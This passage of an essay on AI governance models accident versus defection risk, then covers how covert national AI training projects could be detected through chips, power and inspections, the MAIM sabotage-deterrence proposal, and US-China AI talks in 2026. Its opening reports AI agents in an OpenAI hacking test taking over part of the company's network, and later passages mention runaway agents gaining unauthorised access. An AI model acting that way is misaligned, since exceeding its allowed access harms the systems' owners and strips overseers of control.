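OpenAI does not fit well into either of the argument's two groups. It was not a defector, since it had adopted controls, spent money on them and had not secretly dropped them. But it was not very careful either, since it restarted hacking tests two days after finding that its agents had taken over part of its network. A developer can keep every promise in its safety policy and still lose control of its models, because the policy may not cover what goes wrong.

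The earlier formula for how often a defector gets through omits such accidents. Suppose, as before, that each of twenty developers has a 5% chance of defecting and that the careful ones contain 98% of defections. The chance of an uncontained defection is about 2%. If each developer that does not defect also has an independent 2% chance of an accident that nobody contains in time, the chance that at least one developer causes uncontained harm rises to about 33%. Containing every defection would lower it only to about 32%.

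The 2% figure is invented, and the 2026 accidents were far from catastrophic. But the example shows how accidents can account for most of the risk when careful developers far outnumber defectors. Careful companies also tend to have the most compute and the strongest models, which the majority needs to contain the minority. They can therefore run the most agents and have the most serious accidents. Magma's plan to protect the world with many copies of its own AI would add to this risk.

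Once a company knows about an accident, the accident is easier to stop than a defection. OpenAI's staff could shut down the July test without sanctions, inspectors or anyone's permission. A company can also reduce its accident rate without waiting for its rivals, by fixing its monitoring and giving weekend on-call staff clear authority to end a test.

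## Finding and stopping a hidden AI project

Unlike OpenAI in July, a government that breaks an AI agreement on purpose wants its project to continue. Suppose a state signs an agreement that limits the size of the AI systems anyone may train, then secretly builds one over the limit. Its police and regulators help hide the work, so other states have to find the project from outside and then persuade or force the government to stop.

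### What monitors could observe

Training a very large model takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to hold them, electricity to run them and skilled people to manage the work. Outsiders can look for signs of each.

| Sign | What it could reveal | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Records of who holds which chips | Chips that have gone missing | The state may make its own |
| Suppliers' records | Orders for a data centre nobody declared | Ordinary data centres buy the same parts |
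| Electricity use | A large, steady load | Factories use a lot too, and a project can generate its own |
| Satellite and infrared images | New buildings and waste heat | The purpose of a building is hard to see from above |
| Inspections | What a building contains | The state can refuse entry |
| Whistleblowers and spies | What the project is for | They may be mistaken, or lie |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes, though engineers have yet to build or properly test some of the technology. Data centres need many specialised parts besides AI chips, so the paper suggests asking suppliers to help find undeclared sites. It also suggests comparing declared data centres with their design plans, as nuclear inspectors do with plants, to check for hidden rooms that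 could hold extra chips. Cameras could show whether anyone removes chips to use elsewhere.

Another study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rates the feasibility of human sources as high and predicts that they will be usable within a year. These sources include spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews by international officials. The rating fits the Soviet case, in which defectors revealed what satellites had not. Some methods of finding underground sites may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other construction, according to the same study.

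Developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller groups of chips, which makes satellite images and inspections less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblower programmes and records of who holds the chips could still work, because a project split across twenty buildings needs as many chips as one in a single building, and at least as many people who know about it.

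### How much electricity gives a project away

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. Cooling and other equipment might raise that to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a project with 200,000 chips needs 300 MW, roughly what 250,000 American homes use. A project with 10,000 chips needs only 15 MW.

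The larger project would be hard to miss on most power grids. The study cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so the smaller one would look like many other buildings. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with that technology could power even a large site without the grid.

Hidden projects get harder to detect every year as computing becomes more efficient. According to the same study, chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. The last column of the table also includes an illustrative assumption that better training methods halve the computing needed each year.

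| Years from now | Power for the same capability, better chips only | Better chips and better training methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| 1 | 188 MW | 94 MW |
| 2 | 117 MW | 29 MW |
| 3 | 73 MW | 9 MW |

In this example, a project that stands out today could fit in an ordinary data centre in three years. The agreement's members could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more harmless data centres under inspection. They could also restrict research into more efficient training, which would be even harder to monitor than chips.

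For now, making a project small enough to hide also makes it much slower. If 200,000 chips can train a system in three months, 10,000 of the same chips would take five years. In that time, more employees would have a chance to reveal the project, and the system may be obsolete by the time it is ready.

### Chips compared with fissile material

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare AI chips to uranium. Securing uranium let states limit who could build nuclear weapons, and the three think controlling chips could similarly help keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and require chips to be able to report their location. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

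The comparison works best for production. Both advanced chips and weapons-grade uranium take large, specialised factories that few countries have. Many of the other differences favour somebody with something to hide:

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Little for weapons-grade material | Millions in civilian data centres |
| Physical traces | Radiation and chemical residues | Heat and electricity use, like other computers |
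| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum for a bomb | Falls as training methods improve |
| The finished product | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the model weights can copy them |

Chips are easier for inspectors to track because a manufacturer can give each one a serial number. But there are so many chips that even small errors in an inventory matter. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and an inventory accounted for 99% of them, 100,000 would be missing, enough for ten projects of 10,000 chips each. Many of the missing chips would be broken or in a warehouse, and inspectors would have to find out which ones.

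A state could also rent chips abroad or make its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to develop its own. He thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. Weaker chips use more electricity for the same work, which makes a project easier to spot, but domestically made chips don't appear in foreign sellers' records.

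### Most alarms would be false

Hidden projects are likely to be rare, so even an accurate test would mostly flag innocent sites. Suppose there are 1,000 large data centres, of which two are covert AI projects. A test based on power use and satellite images catches 95% of covert sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It should then raise about 1.9 correct alarms and 49.9 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is correct is

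$$\frac{0.95 \times 2}{0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 998} \approx 3.7\%$$

or about one in 27.

Monitors can improve on this by applying a second test to the flagged sites. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 42% of the sites that fail both are covert. A third such test raises the figure to 93%. But each test also misses some covert sites, so even with one test there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the two projects goes undetected. If governments act only on sites that fail all three tests, that chance rises to about 26%.

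The assumption that the three tests are independent is doubtful. A secret military data centre that complies with the agreement might use a lot of power, give off heat and have guards who turn visitors away, so it could fail all three tests for the same innocent reason. A whistleblower's report or a missing batch of chips is a better second test, because an employee's testimony doesn't depend on what the building looks like from above.

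### From questions to force

Governments that suspect a violation have a range of possible responses, each more dangerous than the last.

| Step | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Clears up an innocent misunderstanding | Warns a guilty government |
| Demand an inspection | Shows what the building contains | The government can refuse |
| Impose sanctions | Makes the project more expensive | They work slowly, if at all |
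| Cut exports of chips and equipment | Stops the project from growing | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Sabotage the project | Delays it | The government can repair the damage and retaliate |
| Use military force | Destroys a known site | It can start a war, and the model may have been copied |

A one-in-27 chance that a site hides an AI project easily justifies asking questions, and probably an inspection, but bombing the building on that evidence would be reckless. Taking these steps in order is slow. Suppose monitors notice a site twelve months before its system will be ready. If questions take two months, a dispute over inspection takes two more and agreeing on sanctions takes another three, the sanctions have only five months to work. North Korea has withstood sanctions for about twenty years. Governments might save time by preparing several steps at once, such as agreeing on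 sanctions before they ask for an inspection.

A threat to cut exports also works only if there are exports left to cut. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for competitive reasons, and China is buying few of the chips it is allowed to buy. The United States therefore has less to offer China for keeping an agreement or to take away if China breaks it.

Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium.

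### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to threaten sabotage in advance, so that they seldom have to carry it out. They argue that a state racing to dominate others through AI could lose control of the system, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and use it to overpower its rivals. The rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project first, by secretly degrading its training runs, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres.

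Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They believe MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell one another clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres.

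This proposal would contain a powerful defector without a world government or much trust. It rests on the claim that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the race between states, so it does not depend on careful companies. It does assume that states can detect a dangerous project in time and disable it for long enough to matter, and that the government behind the project expects them to do so.

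A simple model shows how demanding this is. Let *V* be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, *K* what it loses if others disable the project, and *s* the chance that they do. The threat deters the state only if

$$s > \frac{V}{V+K}$$

If the state gains 100 from success and loses 25 from failure, *s* must be above 80% to deter it. Suppose rivals have a 90% chance of finding the project, a 90% chance of being willing to attack it and a 90% chance of succeeding. The chance that all three happen is only 73%, so the state goes ahead. If it would lose 50 from failure instead, *s* only needs to be above 67%, and the state holds back. Fear of a rival's secret project makes deterrence harder, because holding back is then also risky.

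One objection is that nobody has said what counts as a bid for dominance. The same data centre can serve ordinary customers and train a more powerful model. AI systems may also take over AI research gradually, with no clear moment when a state crosses a line. If the line is vague, one government may cross it by mistake, and another may attack over something its rival thought was allowed. The recommendation to communicate clearly is a partial answer, since states must first decide what to say. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, classing the preparation of cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical problem, but defining the thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended ones with no clear test of success.

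Concealment may be a more serious problem. Nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on finding a secret project, because a state can retaliate after an attack, whose source is usually obvious. MAIM requires rivals to find the project before it succeeds, and the threat of attack gives states a reason to hide or bury their data centres. Letting rivals see inside would reduce the danger of surprise, but it would also show them what to attack. A government may accept that risk if it can see inside its rival's data centres too, but it is unlikely to do so if it plans to cheat. Transparency would therefore mostly help with states that want to avoid a misunderstanding.

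The third difficulty is escalation. A nuclear-armed state might respond to a strike on its data centres with a strike of its own. Building data centres far from cities would reduce the deaths from a strike, making the threat of one more believable. It would also make attacks more tempting, including attacks prompted by false alarms. Covert sabotage is less provocative, but a government that discovers it may not know who was responsible or whether worse is coming. After the 2026 break-ins, it would also have to consider whether the intruder was a company's runaway agent.

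MAIM probably describes fairly well how governments would think about a rival's visible, enormous AI project, and that may make them more cautious about building one. It offers much less protection against a small hidden project. It also relies on sabotage being easy, which may become less true over time, because a state with very strong AI could use it to find and fix the security holes that saboteurs need.

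### Inspectors, and regulators who protect their own

A treaty with inspections would make false alarms much less of a problem. In the earlier example, the first test flags about 52 sites, which an international team could check within a year by visiting one a week. Refusals would also help identify covert sites. If 5% of innocent owners and 90% of guilty ones refused entry, a flagged site whose owner refused would have about a 41% chance of being covert, up from 3.7%.

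In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, published a draft of such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research that brings superintelligence closer. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The researchers think the treaty would be technically sufficient today, but admit that advances in AI could make it less effective and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

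Deterrence and a treaty can support each other. Inspections help states avoid attacking innocent sites, and the possibility of an attack gives a government a reason to admit inspectors. But a treaty can also limit its members before anyone feels threatened enough to consider sabotage, a considerable advantage if the last stage of AI development is fast.

Any treaty would probably leave most routine checks to national regulators, which may protect the companies they supervise. A regulator that answers to the government can hardly discipline a company the government regards as a national champion. Local officials may also ignore violations to protect jobs and investment. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong, where much of the illegal CFC-11 also came from, under-reported pollution and disabled monitors. This changed only when the central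 government sent its own inspectors.

Central inspectors are no help if the central government is cheating. International inspectors then need the right to visit undeclared sites, and enough evidence to know which sites to request. China's civil nuclear industry gives some grounds for hope, because the IAEA carries out inspections there alongside national regulators who are not independent of the Communist Party. For AI, accurate records and access to the machines may likewise matter more than the national regulator's independence.

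American regulators could shield companies too. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the Trump administration has created a secret system much like licensing for the most advanced American models. Even if officials apply it strictly, China cannot confirm this. A China Central Television post, widely read as setting out Beijing's conditions for AI talks, demanded that the United States first prove its rules work on its own companies, including through outside audits. The think tank considers this demand mostly met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That seems generous, since the audits are more than a year away and the main federal rules are still secret.

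### The US-China dialogue by December 2026

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Earlier that month Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A later ChinaTalk analysis found that much of China's progress depends on following American work, which suggests he may have been wrong about how Chinese companies would respond.

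After Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical apart from the American insistence on "super intelligence". The White House promised another exchange by November, while the Chinese statement scheduled it for November.

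The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks, which give a rough measure of progress:

| Proposal | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An emergency channel for AI safety concerns | Agreed in September, with details still to settle |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None announced |
| A working group on slowing AI development | A general dialogue, with no announced mandate on pace |
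| A declaration that both sides will publish safety research | None announced |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | Similar remarks by each president, but no joint text announced |

The lack of a definition matters most for enforcement. China wants to separate real dangers from "merely technological competition", and the United States would need to draw the same distinction before it could say which Chinese projects it would sabotage or punish.

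Before the US and China can use the incident channel, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on, according to Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks one likely trigger for its use is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. A call from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking another accident like the Hugging Face attack for deliberate sabotage. The channel would not reveal a hidden project, because the government behind the project would not report it.

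Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, with aims that included sharing good practice for testing advanced models. It is unclear whether the meeting counted as the promised November exchange. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", a notable change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

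Bessent described a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation solely on an AI system's decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. The governments would still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As with autonomous drones, monitoring would be difficult even if both governments acted in good faith.

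After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought its limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes limits harder to accept. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip restrictions, and China objected. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government has announced a limit on AI training or a right to inspect the other's data centres, so a hidden project like the one described here would not yet break any agreement between them.
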